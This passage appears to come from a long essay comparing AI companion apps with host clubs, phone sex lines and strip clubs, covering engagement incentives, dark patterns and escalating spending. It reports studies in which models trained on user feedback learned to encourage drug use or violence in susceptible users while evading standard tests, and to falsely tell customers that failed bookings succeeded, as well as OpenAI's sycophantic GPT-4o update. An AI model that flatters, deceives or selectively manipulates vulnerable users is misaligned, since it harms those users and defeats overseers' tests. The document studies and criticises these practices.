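The signal that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back a month later. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two is probably real, but the difference between the second and third may not be. A company that relies on subscriptions would have good reason to reject the first signal, while one that sells advertisements would have to weigh longer sessions against lost users. This result is consistent with the subscriber formula, which treats hours and loyalty as separate quantities.

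Chai's paper reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of some figures, but its main results come from randomised tests on real users. It measured success by conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention. Retention doesn't distinguish users who return every night because the app cheers them up from those who return every night but wish they didn't.

The chatbot in these tests was very small by current standards, and less is publicly known about how companion companies train their models now. KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom* reports a Talkie employee's claim that user feedback had shaped every aspect of the app's design. That could refer to anything from the colour scheme to the characters' replies. MiniMax tells investors that it expects advertising to keep contributing as "user base and engagement levels expand".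 This shows that MiniMax has a financial motive to increase engagement, but not which signals it trains its models on.

### When approval is the signal

A company could ask users whether they liked a reply instead of measuring whether they stayed. This has problems of its own, although it sounds more respectful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with users played by another language model, which rated its replies. The researchers then updated the model towards the well-rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones.

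Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell customers that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rewarded the good news.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The background notes on these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on everyone else implied independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice, because no single way of responding could earn top ratings from both groups. Flowers's per-minute phone operators also earned the most from needy callers, but here the targeting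 emerged from training without anybody intending it.

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to change the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and talked customers out of booking instead.

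The users were simulated, and the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulation. They concede that some of their settings are unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to single out susceptible users, if such users exist and their writing reveals their susceptibility. It doesn't show how many such people use companion apps. A companion that remembers months of conversation would have more clues than a few lines of background notes provide.

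Five months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

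Before launch, OpenAI ran a live comparison of the kind Chai used, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the new version because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

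OpenAI wanted replies that people liked, and nothing in its account suggests that it was trying to prolong conversations. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still says such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Chai's results lend this some support. A reward model trained to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to favour the top rating had almost no effect.

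### The critics, and what holds a company back

Muldoon and Parke argue that the problem lies in the business as well as in how particular models are trained. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which people come to a companion app for relief from loneliness but the company can profit by prolonging it. In their account, constant affirmation makes the app a habit and then a main source of comfort. This leaves the user exposed, because the company can change the character or its price at any time. Over time, the companion may replace human relationships that would have taken more effort but been more rewarding. They also describe "emotional upselling loops", in which a company deepens an attachment and then charges for the next stage of it.

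Muldoon and Parke accept that a company and its users have some interests in common, since people pay for a service they value, but think those interests diverge once attachment comes at the expense of wellbeing. The subscriber formula supports part of this, because low churn is valuable however a company charges. It gives less support to the idea that companies profit from loneliness itself. A sociable subscriber who enjoys ten minutes a day with her companion pays the same fee as a lonely one and costs less to serve. The paradox therefore depends on lonely users cancelling less or spending more. That seems likely, and a company could check it against its own records, but Muldoon and Parke offer a theory of the industry without measuring it.

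They also write that advertising is not yet a primary source of income for companion apps. But it was the largest source for Talkie and Xingye in both 2024 and 2025, so their warning about advertising is more pressing than they realised.

Figueroa objects to advertisements that pass as part of the conversation. Suppose a user confides that she feels unattractive, and the companion sympathises and then recommends a skin cream. Even if everything it tells her about the cream is true, she is misled, because she takes the recommendation as concern from a confidant when a manufacturer has paid for it. Figueroa draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that each social setting has its own expectations about what people share and for what purpose. We tell a friend things that we would keep from a salesman, and a hidden advertisement gives the salesman the trust and confidences we meant for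 the friend. This is close to the mismatch that Zelizer's work points to.

Figueroa would prohibit undisclosed promotion in such conversations and clearly separate commercial exchanges from non-commercial ones. One precedent is the US government's case against Joe Camel, the cartoon animal that advertised cigarettes in a style associated with children's entertainment. Figueroa finds that companion apps have not yet fully adopted this kind of advertising, so the argument is partly a warning about the future.

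Advertising may be hard to separate from conversation when the app itself is the product being sold. If a companion says "I miss you" just before a subscription runs out, the message may be a sales pitch even though it promotes only the relationship. A ban on hidden promotion would also leave companies with an incentive to lengthen sessions, because clearly labelled banners beside the chat earn money by the view too.

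Companies have their own reasons for restraint. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, although test users had liked it, which shows that concern for reputation can restrain a company. But that version's flattery was conspicuous and reached a very large number of people at once. If a companion behaved badly only with the most suggestible 2% of its users, as the model of Williams and colleagues did, most customers and reviewers would see a decent product, and the people it harmed might be the last to complain.

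Churn also restrains a company. People can leave an app that they feel is wasting their time, and Chai's retention figures suggest that a company which only prolongs conversations will keep fewer users than it could have. But churn is a weak safeguard because it measures how many people leave, not why. Subscribers who stay because they are content count the same as those who stay because leaving feels like abandoning somebody. A company can also reduce churn by making it harder to say goodbye.

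Computing costs are the most concrete restraint. Irvine and colleagues found that choosing among sixteen candidate replies instead of four would have lengthened conversations by about another 14%. Chai kept to four because generating sixteen would have quadrupled the cost and slowed replies, which puts users off. MiniMax spent $23.6 million in 2024 on serving its consumer apps, mostly on computing, and earned $21.8 million from them. The apps earned a gross margin of under 5% in the first nine months of 2025, and a company with margins that low has to consider whether long sessions bring in enough revenue to cover their cost.

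Investors can loosen this restraint by paying for growth. MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, almost four times what its consumer apps earned that year. Serving users is also getting cheaper relative to what they bring in. MiniMax's company-wide cost of sales fell from 125% of revenue in 2023 to 77% in the first nine months of 2025. Even where computing is expensive, the expense discourages only long conversations. A subscriber who could not bear to cancel, but talks to her companion for only a few minutes before bed, costs very little to serve.

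## How affection is simulated, and what limits a human performer

A subscriber who can't bear to cancel presumably feels that the companion would mind. Hosts, phone operators and dancers have long made a living by creating that feeling. Much of their technique is ordinary courtesy, which helps explain why customers find it hard to recognise as a performance.

### An evening at Fantasy

Takeyama recorded, line by line, much of her first evening with Shin, the host who had approached her on the street. Two helpers joined him at her table in the club, which she calls Fantasy. One host asked if anyone had told her that she looked like a television announcer. When she said no, he explained that he meant one at a local station, with the unsophisticated beauty of the countryside, and everyone laughed. Other hosts later told her that this was a standard technique. Plain flattery can annoy or even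 disgust a customer, so the host follows a compliment with a mild, joking put-down to make it easier to accept.

The questions that gauged Takeyama's wealth sounded like more small talk, and a man who simply liked her might have asked them too. One helper asked whether she lived in a house or an apartment, and how many rooms it had. Another supposed that a student must enjoy afternoon tea every day, and asked which sweets she had eaten. Cakes from a department store would have suggested a different budget from supermarket cakes. She preferred to keep her finances to herself, so she said she'd had a chocolate bar.

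Meanwhile Shin's knee touched hers. She moved her leg, and it happened again. Then he leaned over and asked in her ear whether she was having a good time. He had no need to whisper the question, but whispering gave them something the others at the table did not share. At the bar afterwards he chose seats at the counter, explaining that people relax more side by side than face to face, and remarked that he liked intelligent women, without saying whether he meant her.

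Shin insisted on paying the bar bill, which came to about 4,000 yen. Takeyama later learned that hosts treat such bills as an investment. This one was small compared with an ordinary night at Fantasy, which cost at least 25,000 yen. Even so, the gesture can be persuasive. A customer in her fifties told Takeyama that her host must think her special, because he had taken her out to dinner and paid.

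Shin left Takeyama unsure of his motives, and she thinks no customer can completely settle that doubt about a host. If a lawyer asks a client what she does at weekends, the question stands out because it isn't part of their business. A host's business is getting to know the customer, so he would behave the same way whether he was selling or courting. Assuming the worst doesn't settle the matter either, because hosts do sometimes fall for their customers.

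Takeyama got closest to an answer from what Shin did next. For a few days he sent her personal messages, then only the general ones he sent to all his clients. When he heard that the management had given her permission to do research at the club, he stopped writing. She took this to mean he no longer saw her as a likely customer. A woman who keeps spending never gets this evidence, because she never sees how her host would treat her if she stopped. Takeyama had also expected business motives from the start, which probably made her quicker than most customers to notice them.

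### Characters on the telephone

A host can watch a customer's face and match his laughter and the pace of his drinking to hers. A phone operator has only her voice, and she and her caller are strangers, so they lack the allusions and private jokes that people who know each other well use. Hall argues that operators make up for this by borrowing pornography's stock scenes, which most callers already know.

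The training manual that Hall reprints, from a New York line called 970-LIVE, tells operators to start with a character who resembles "the ideal woman" and ask what the caller does for fun. They must leave it to the caller to initiate sex. If he would rather talk to someone else, the operator should become someone else and not waste time feeling insulted. Letting the caller lead makes the conversation seem to follow his wishes, much as Shin's remark about intelligent women left Takeyama to draw her own conclusion. The manual's instruction to insist that invented stories really happened serves the same purpose, since a confidence means little to a caller who thinks it is fiction. But the manual also reminds the operator that she is not her character, a distinction she must remember while being paid to blur it for the caller.

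Hall interviewed eleven women and one man in San Francisco, most of whom took calls themselves. The man, whom she calls Andy, worked as a woman named Emily, among others. He held the receiver higher and spoke in a soft, breathy voice, and when he taped himself he heard two separate people. Another operator, Sheila, said that callers who asked for a Black woman often refused to believe that the Black women on the line were Black, because they didn't match the stereotype. The same callers loved a colleague who put on the stereotyped voice. They believed performers who matched their expectations, and whether the performer was telling the truth made little difference.

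Hall's interviewees thought of themselves as storytellers in charge of the conversation, though they admitted they had to keep the stories simple for their audience. Their confidence may not be typical, because they generally supported the industry and many worked for companies owned by women.

### The second name

The anthropologist Katherine Frank worked as a stripper for six years and, for *G-Strings and Sympathy* (2002), interviewed 30 male regulars at clubs where customers could not touch the dancers. According to a review by Steinberg (2005), almost all of the men cared a great deal about whether a dancer was being genuine and had devised elaborate systems for telling which ones were. Salon's interview with Frank, *G-strings and Ph.D.s* (2003), sums up their attitude as a belief that the other customers were deluded but that "she really does like me".

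Dancers knew what the men were looking for and supplied it. A dancer might have two invented names, one for the stage and another to reveal in conversation as if it were her real one. Some gave out a "home" number that belonged to a mobile phone they kept for regulars. A private name or phone number was therefore not proof of friendship, because a dancer could offer either whenever she liked.

Even so, Steinberg reports Frank's finding that dancers looked forward to seeing their regulars and came to care about them to some degree, though usually less than they pretended. The regulars could be less guarded at the club than elsewhere. Most were married, and many said they loved their wives. Frank argues that the visits helped hold many of these marriages together, because the club was real enough to be exciting but remained a fantasy. She had met all of these men at work, so her study offers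 little evidence about customers who had given up the clubs out of boredom or because they had run out of money.

### One boyfriend for everybody

In 2024 the Chinese social app Soul introduced an AI boyfriend whose username translates as "With-you". A photograph of a young woman waiting for him at a Hangzhou railway station later spread widely on Chinese social media. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 15 women and one man who had used the character for at least three weeks, and analysed 56 of its public posts. Lai also kept a diary of her own conversations with it.

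Most of the human techniques have a counterpart in the app. The character has an invented daily life, with posts about going for a drive and running a start-up. It is 188 cm tall and looking for "a little princess to spoil". On voice calls it pauses, laughs and breathes. A "Love Diary" summarises parts of the user's conversations from the boyfriend's point of view, combining remembered details with claims about his feelings. A bar on the screen fills as the relationship grows closer, and users can pay to fill it faster.

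But the character lacked Shin's patience. A 22-year-old student said it called her "baby" immediately, when she had expected them to grow close slowly. One day, as soon as Lai logged in, it asked whether she missed it and wanted a kiss. When a graduate student told it to slow down, it answered that it was her husband and asked why it couldn't show affection. Lai and Cheon attribute much of the discomfort to *hanxu*, a Chinese norm of reserve under which people earn intimacy gradually. A simpler cause may also be that the endearments come before the speaker has learned anything about the listener, so she has little reason to think they are meant for her in particular.

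The app also made memory errors, calling the student by a stranger's name and telling Lai that she had sent it a photograph when she hadn't. In Takeyama's *Commodified Romance in A Tokyo Host Club*, hosts at Fantasy noticed when a customer had a new fringe or different eyeshadow. Noticing such details gives a customer evidence that the host has been paying attention. When the AI boyfriend got them wrong, users had to remind it who they were, and some began to see it as a tool rather than a boyfriend.

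The selling was clumsy too. When a pharmacy clerk confided that she was feeling low, the character suggested that she buy it a virtual "teddy bear ice cream". A teacher wondered why a chief executive needed her money. Shin had paid a small bill to make a commercial evening feel like a date, whereas the app's request for a small payment reminded the user that she was a customer. These mistakes gave users some protection. A model with a better memory and sense of timing would make fewer of them, which would make it a better companion but leave users less protected.

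Users of With-you knew it was software, so they had no need to wonder whether a man secretly liked them, but some did wonder whether they were special to it. On Soul's public pages, Lai found other women calling themselves With-you's wife and posting their own chats. She felt angry and betrayed, although she was studying the app. When she confronted the character, it denied everything, and later it insisted that she was its only wife. A host also has other customers, but they don't usually publish his messages.

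Several people still valued the app. One woman said it answered at once when she wrote at 2 a.m., and that in those moments her feelings were acknowledged. Another, whose mother had died by suicide, found it a steadier outlet for her grief than her friends were. The study had only sixteen participants, recruited through another social network, so it can't show how common either experience is. It also left out anyone who gave up on the app in the first three weeks.

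### Tiredness, closing time and pity

Human performers get tired, go home and have feelings of their own, each of which limits how much a customer can get from them. No host could answer every message sent at 2 a.m., for example.

Frank was too tired to work more than four nights a week, although she had earned more than $1,000 on her best nights. Hosts at Fantasy were often drunk or exhausted after work. One customer, Akemi, told Takeyama that her host frequently slept beside her without having sex. Exhaustion limited how often a customer could see a particular performer, which gave her some time away from him, but it also harmed his health.

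Closing time helped the customer more, because it ended the evening without either person having to end it. At about one in the morning, the music at Fantasy died down and Shin brought the bill, so Takeyama saw what she owed and had a reason to leave. Hosts could get around this by taking a customer to a bar or messaging her the next day, but that took up their free time, so they had some reason to limit it. An app can continue the same conversation at any hour without taking up a performer's free time.

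A host can look after only so many customers. Shin told Takeyama that he had lost several clients after a promotion, probably because he had become too busy to give them personal attention. A host with little time pursues the women who can pay. This gave some protection to women who had no money and so weren't worth the effort, as Takeyama discovered when the messages stopped, but none to women with savings. Limited time also helped hosts sell drinks. Daisuke, another host at Fantasy, explained that a customer who had him to herself all evening tended to spend less. If he left her with his helpers for a while, she would begin to wonder whose table he was at and order another bottle to bring him back.

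An app doesn't have to choose between customers as a host does, since one model can talk to millions of people at once. Computing costs give the company some reason to limit free users, but a message to someone with little money costs far less than an evening of a host's time, so the app can pursue people a host would ignore. The company has less natural scarcity to exploit, but it can create some by capping messages or charging for faster progress, as Soul does.

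Disgust mostly protects the worker, and only if she is free to act on it. The San Francisco operators could turn down a call or hang up. Many refused callers who wanted to dominate them and allowed no reply except "yes sir", though one operator who took such calls said she could wash dishes during them. Andy said he could absorb the callers' contempt for women if he wasn't careful. Refusing a rude caller might improve his manners, but it doesn't help polite callers who are spending too much.

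As far as anyone can tell, software has no such feelings for a user to fear, which is part of its appeal. The student who disliked being called "baby" also said she could show the AI boyfriend a negative side she hid from her friends. When the app refuses something, it is following rules people have set. During a mildly sexual joke, Soul withdrew Lai's message and the character asked her not to say such things. She felt humiliated, as she might have with a person, but the refusal came from the platform's moderation, which follows Chinese rules on obscenity.

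Pity is the limit most likely to help a customer, because it gives the performer a reason to stop taking her money, but a good salesman learns to overcome it. Hikaru, a host at Fantasy, was the favourite of Sachiko, a widow who had spent more than $600,000 on him. He told Takeyama that he was touched by her devotion and sometimes felt bad about what he was doing. But once a host becomes sympathetic, he said, "it becomes a dead end". He reminded himself that it was only a job and, instead of taking less of her money, tried to serve her sincerely in return for it.

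Whether a worker's pity protects customers seems to depend largely on what the worker loses by acting on it. King comforted weeping callers on his fixed-price calls, but Flowers's colleagues on the per-minute lines stopped counselling callers because it lost them the call.

A company can build substitutes for all of these limits into an app, such as a closing time or a model trained to detect distress and stop selling. But a tired host goes home whether or not his employer has a policy about it, while an app stops only if somebody decides it should, and that decision may cost the company money.

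### The workers behind the profiles

Even with human workers, a company can arrange the work so that customers never notice the workers' limits. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a trained air-cargo agent who couldn't find work in aviation, took a job in Nairobi as a "chat moderator". In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), he describes answering intimate messages under three to five invented identities at a time. Like the chatters who write on behalf of online creators, he shared each profile with strangers on other shifts, and had to read back through the conversation so that the customer wouldn't notice the change. He earned 5 cents a message, or $3 an hour if he sent one every minute without a break.

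Asia came to believe that he had been impersonating AI companions, training them, or both. Customers sometimes asked whether he was real or asked questions that seemed designed to catch a bot, and the company recorded everything he wrote. His suspicion is reasonable, but the company never confirmed it. A customer who suspected an ordinary fake profile might have asked the same questions, and firms that pay by the message have other reasons to keep records.

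The shift system made Asia's characters somewhat like software. One of them, "Jessica", could keep answering after the person who played her had gone to bed. The rules also did not let Asia refuse or skip a conversation, whatever the customer requested. As a straight man, he felt revulsion when men asked him for sex and he had to reply as a willing woman, but he stayed polite and seductive. He told strangers that he loved them while his wife slept three metres away, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from explaining the job to her. He felt tired, disgusted and guilty, but these feelings gave customers no reason to log off.

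Asia also interviewed seven colleagues, one of whom said that his partner had left him and taken their two-year-old son. These accounts come from people with grievances against the industry and can't establish how most chat workers fare, but they illustrate how far the performance could go. The platform periodically checked that its workers weren't bots. During one check Asia panicked and defended his character instead, insisting that he was a real woman and talking about his periods.

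## How spending and intimacy escalate

At Fantasy, the Tokyo host club where Takeyama did fieldwork between 2003 and 2005, a first visit cost an introductory 5,000 yen. After that, the minimum was 25,000 to 30,000 yen a night, with no maximum.

The low first price suits people who are only curious. The three regulars whose first visits Takeyama describes in detail all went along with friends, and none expected to fall for a host. A customer who comes back names one host as hers, and everything she orders from then on counts towards his sales.

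He then starts to see her outside the club. Fumi, a self-employed saleswoman in her forties, was not attracted to her host, Daisuke, at first. He phoned and texted until she believed he was serious, and he visited her office to decorate it. When she invited him to a fireworks display, he spent 100,000 yen on a summer kimono to match hers. They went on to Fantasy the same night, and she ordered a 600,000-yen bottle of whisky to thank him. If he kept half of that, he earned three times what the kimono had cost him. Daisuke told Takeyama that he liked Fumi as a client and a person, and that becoming a customer's boyfriend gave him grounds to ask her for financial support. Fumi secretly preferred her friend's host.

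Champagne makes the bill much higher. The hosts may gather to drink a bottle in one go, or pour it over a stack of glasses called a champagne tower. A tower costs about 1.5 million yen ($10,000), according to Unseen Japan's profile of Sasaki Chiwawa, a writer who has gone to host clubs since she was 18. She has bought one but usually spends 30,000 to 50,000 yen a visit, so a customer can spend heavily once and then return to her normal spending.

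Monthly rankings give customers a reason to buy champagne even if they don't want to drink it. Yuki, a company owner's wife who spent about $10,000 a month at Fantasy, drank no alcohol but ordered expensive bottles to increase her host's sales. According to an AFP report carried by CTV News, a host's rise in the rankings reassured women that their money had achieved something.

Some hosts also make physical intimacy depend on spending. Yoshi, a host at Fantasy, said he would sleep with a client if she asked and was spending a million yen a month. Takeyama suspects that hosts sometimes make up such rules afterwards, since a host is unlikely to mention the times when sex didn't lead to more spending. But Yoshi said that one woman in her fifties doubled her spending after they had sex and soon made him the club's top host.

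The same sequence appears in more recent cases. Unseen Japan describes a young woman, Yūna, who paid 1,000 yen for her first hour of unlimited drinks. Her host professed his love and coaxed her into buying champagne to make him number one. At one point she moved in with him, and he asked her to fill in a marriage application.

### Drinking on credit

A customer who has to pay at the end of the evening can spend only what she has or can borrow elsewhere. Tab credit removes that limit. Takeoka describes it as, in effect, a loan from the host, whose ranking is credited with the sale immediately but who owes the club the money if she disappears.

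That liability often doesn't make hosts careful about lending, because a sale can also improve their chance of winning a prize. In the invented example from the discussion of rankings, a ¥50,000 bottle earned the host ¥25,000 in commission and, near the end of the month, another ¥60,000 on average by improving his chance of a prize. If he keeps both even when the customer never pays, he owes the club ¥50,000 but is still ¥35,000 ahead on average. With no prize at stake, he would gain ¥25,000 if she paid and lose ¥25,000 if she didn't, so he would lend only to women who were more likely than not to pay.

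Once the month ends, the host's ranking is settled, but the customer still owes money. Every ¥50,000 he collects is ¥50,000 he doesn't have to cover himself, twice what he would earn by selling another bottle. So a host who was charming when he sold her champagne on the 30th may press her to pay a week later. If she can't repay him from her wages, he has a motive to find her better-paid work.

Some hosts introduce indebted clients to brokers called scouts, who send them into the sex trade, according to police cited by CTV News. Unseen Japan reports that police arrested a host at a club called LOVE on suspicion of arranging the prostitution of a customer who had run up 10 million yen in debt.

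It is harder to say how often this happens. Police received about 2,800 reports connected with host clubs in 2024, up from 2,100 two years earlier, but these ranged from drinks nobody had ordered to prostitution. The Week's *Why Japan is clamping down on host clubs* cites a study in which more than 40% of women arrested for selling sex at a well-known pickup spot were trying to earn money for host clubs. The figure doesn't separate women under pressure to repay a debt from women saving for their next visit, or show what share of all customers end up selling sex.

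The host clubs' association abolished tab credit in April 2024, but Friday Digital's *Shinjuku Kabukicho’s Persistent Financial Troubles from Account Receivable to Advance* reports that "advances" have replaced it. Takeoka expects some customers to turn to consumer loans or loan sharks if clubs stop lending.

Spending can also rise without a tab. Akemi, who took up sex work to support her host, told Takeyama that she earned $5,000 one month and spent $3,000 of it on him. The next month she earned $10,000 and spent $8,000, so all of the extra $5,000 went to him.

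### How the customer loses control

Ryu, a veteran host at Fantasy, told Takeyama that a host at first does what the customer wants so that she will like him. Once he is sure she has fallen in love, he gradually takes charge without letting her notice. He never forces her to visit, because she has to want to see him.

Nakamura Usagi, a well-known writer, described the same change from the customer's side. She reportedly spent 15 million yen at her favourite host clubs in 2001. In a newspaper interview that Takeyama quotes, she said that the customer controls the relationship at first, but "before you know it, he's the one in control". A woman who has fallen for her host listens to him because she wants him to think better of her. Nakamura also had a stake in her host's ranking, because she felt unable to put a number on her own worth and it seemed to rise when he moved up. Another customer,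 quoted by The Week, said she spent more "because I didn't want him to dislike me".

Hosts protect this arrangement by asking clients indirectly to spend. When Yoshi's sales were low, he might tell a client that she was the only person he could ask for help. If she later blamed him for what she had spent, he could answer that he had never forced her and the decision was hers.

Even a customer with few illusions can start changing her habits to please a host. Yuki told Takeyama that there was no genuine love in a host club. She had picked a top-ranking host, Ken, and didn't much care which man it was. But when she learned that Ken disliked women who smoked, she gave up smoking.

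Sachiko's spending went much further. She was a 42-year-old widow with a job and two daughters, and thought flirting with hosts was stupid. In December 2002 she visited Fantasy with a friend after a year-end party and met Hikaru, a new 29-year-old host. She thought his plain suit and short hair made him look nothing like a host. A senior host monopolised her that night. She got rid of him by taking him home in a taxi, then went straight back to find Hikaru.

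Sachiko began visiting twice a week, and within a few months she had helped make Hikaru one of the club's top hosts. Over three years she spent more than 70 million yen, roughly $700,000, from her husband's insurance money. Takeyama elsewhere puts the total at over $600,000. If she kept up two visits a week, she spent about 225,000 yen a visit, nine times the lowest price of an evening there. She told Takeyama that she had always been the one who looked after other people, and that the hosts' attention made her feel free. She said she would not have gone to the club if Hikaru hadn't been there, and described him as a person who "happened to be a host".

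Hikaru's income depended heavily on Sachiko, but she couldn't use this to bargain with him because she didn't know his affection was for sale. He regarded her as a client, while she believed that he had felt the same attraction as she did when they met.

A host's control can also disappear. Ryu told Takeyama about Akira, a former top host whose client had lavished gifts on him and begged him to leave the business. When he did, she gave him a flat and a bar to run. She then became more demanding, stopped trying to please him, and eventually ended the relationship. Akira lost everything she had provided and went back to hosting. Ryu said this happened because a host is an ordinary man outside the club, and women won't pay for a man they can easily see every day.

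### The first days with five companion apps

Companion apps also start cheaply and then ask users to spend more, but their characters declare affection much sooner. Rauh and colleagues chose Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi from a list of more than 130 apps and tested them in three rounds in late 2025. In the first round, a researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, they explored each app without paying, including its settings, shops and games. In the third, they bought a little virtual currency and then a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and then messaged the character.

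The team looked for "dark patterns", meaning designs that, intentionally or not, steer a user's choices or information in the company's favour at the user's expense. They also recorded human-like features and sexual content. The table shows how many instances they found.

| App | Dark patterns in information or choices | Human-like features | Sexualised or erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 50 | 51 | 0 |
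| Nomi | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| HiWaifu | 35 | 19 | 2 |
| Linky | 34 | 18 | 24 |
| Paradot | 31 | 58 | 4 |

These counts are a poor guide to which app does the most harm, because an app with more screens has more to count. But they do suggest that Replika and Paradot draw people in with characters that seem to have lives and feelings, while Linky relies much more on sex.

The most common problem with choices was lopsided presentation, such as a large subscribe button beside a tiny "X" to decline. The researchers recorded another 89 dark patterns that fitted neither group, and they disagreed about these more often. They disagreed, for example, about whether a character's thank-you message after a purchase should count.

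In all five apps, characters commonly expressed openness, vulnerability and longing from the start. Shin, the host who took Takeyama to Fantasy, had spent an evening hinting that he might like her. An app's character doesn't have to wait for signs of interest, and the company loses little if one user doesn't respond to a declaration of affection.

HiWaifu and Linky showed sexualised content on their opening screens. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a message came from a person or an AI character. They had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn the notifications off. They had registered as a man looking for women, so other users might see different content, although some of this material appeared before they entered a preference.

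Replika had no erotic content in the test, but its avatar appeared behind the subscription offer and expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. A user who buys it a gift may have much the same motive as Fumi when she ordered the whisky. But Fumi's order raised Daisuke's sales, while the avatar gets nothing from the gift and the company keeps the money.

Replika, Linky and Paradot also assign the relationship a level, which users raise through certain actions. Higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. Unlike Yoshi, who kept his million-yen threshold to himself, these apps show users their progress. All three give users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and Linky puts this reward on its subscription page, so users see the offer whenever they collect it. Virtual currency also makes real spending harder to track, and coins left over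 from one purchase give users a reason to make another.

The study describes what a new user encounters but doesn't show how that user's spending develops. The researchers sent only a few messages, used one kind of profile and had no access to purchase records. Observing how an app encourages people over months would require someone to use it for that long.

### Nine months with Xingye

In *Gamifying intimacy*, Ge and Hu studied Xingye, MiniMax's companion app for the Chinese market, from May 2024 to January 2025. One of them used the app daily, in sessions of at least two hours, for casual talk, emotional support and romantic role-play, and kept a journal of the experience. The researchers saved the exchanges for analysis.

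Xingye awards "affection points" for repeated interaction with a character. Points unlock new turns in the story and changes to the character's appearance. Progress depends on regular use rather than skill, so someone who chats every day advances even if the conversations are poor.

The app also has card draws, a type of reward borrowed from mobile games and often called gacha. The user draws a card without knowing which one will appear, and some cards are rare. Linky has a version in which each draw costs virtual currency. Unlike a customer ordering a champagne tower, a user who wants a particular card can't find out the total price beforehand. If, for illustration, a card had a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, it would take 100 draws on average to get it, but 37% of users would still not have it after 100 draws, and 13% would not have it after 200.

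Ge and Hu argue that these systems turn affection into a routine of small tasks, and that a user may come to see a missed day as a personal failure. Their descriptions of the app are solid, but their argument about other people's feelings is based on their own experience, as they did not track what other users felt or spent.

The points and cards seem to bring in little money directly, since MiniMax's accounts show that Talkie and Xingye together earn far less from top-ups than from advertising. If Xingye's own figures are similar, its relationship levels benefit the company more by keeping people in the app than by persuading them to buy things.

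### The two sequences compared

| Step | Host club | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A cheap first visit | Usually free |
| First signs of affection | Hints the customer has to interpret | Open declarations, often at once |
| Contact between sessions | Personal messages, dinners and outings | Notifications and daily rewards |
| Spending more | Champagne that lifts the host's ranking | Subscriptions, gifts and, in some apps, card draws |
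| Becoming closer | Dates, sometimes sex or talk of marriage | Features unlocked at higher levels |
| Running out of money | A tab, an "advance" or a loan | The free version |

Subscriptions keep spending low. The minimum price of one night at Fantasy was about the same as two years of Character.AI's paid tier. Virtual currency sets no such limit, so apps that sell it are more like the host club.

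Neither study describes an app that lends its users money, or anything like the scouts who place indebted women in sex work. A user can still run up a credit-card bill on virtual gifts, but the company has already been paid and has no debt to collect. The closest thing to working for one's companion is creating characters, which is much milder. Xingye users can sell the characters they design to other users for tokens, and three of the apps in the other study reward people for creating popular ones.

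The customer's fear of losing the companion's good opinion also applies only partly to AI companions. A host can think less of a woman who stops spending, and she has no direct control over his opinion. Xingye's users can't change the company's prices, but they can adjust a character's personality during a conversation or edit what it said, which makes its disapproval less of a threat.

A host times his appeals for champagne to the monthly ranking. An app could time its offers more effectively by using a record of each user's conversations to reach her when she is lonely. Muldoon and Parke warn of something similar in their account of emotional upselling.

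There is little evidence so far that companies time offers to a user's mood. Rauh and colleagues found sales pitches at moments when a user would probably want to see the next screen. Paradot, for example, announced that a character was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the researcher tried to read them. But the offer could have appeared at that point for everybody. Soul's AI boyfriend came closer to mood-based timing when it recommended a virtual ice cream to a dejected user, though one remark can't show whether the company had planned it. Researchers could test for such timing by running pairs of identical accounts, with one user cheerful and the other miserable, and comparing when the offers arrive.

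## What happens when the customer tries to leave

A warning poster from Japan's National Police Agency lists things that staff at host clubs and similar venues say to customers. The most prominent is a demand to order champagne "if you don't want to break up". In other lines, a host promises marriage if he becomes number one, or threatens to post a customer's name on social media if she can't pay. According to the poster, a man who says these things is after the customer's money or body and is not a boyfriend who cares about her. The poster doesn't show how often hosts say these things.

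The champagne line works only on a customer who thinks she has a relationship to lose. If she believes the host is her boyfriend, she has to pay to keep what she thought she already had, and he can ask again next week. A regular who knows she is buying an evening's company can refuse and try another club.

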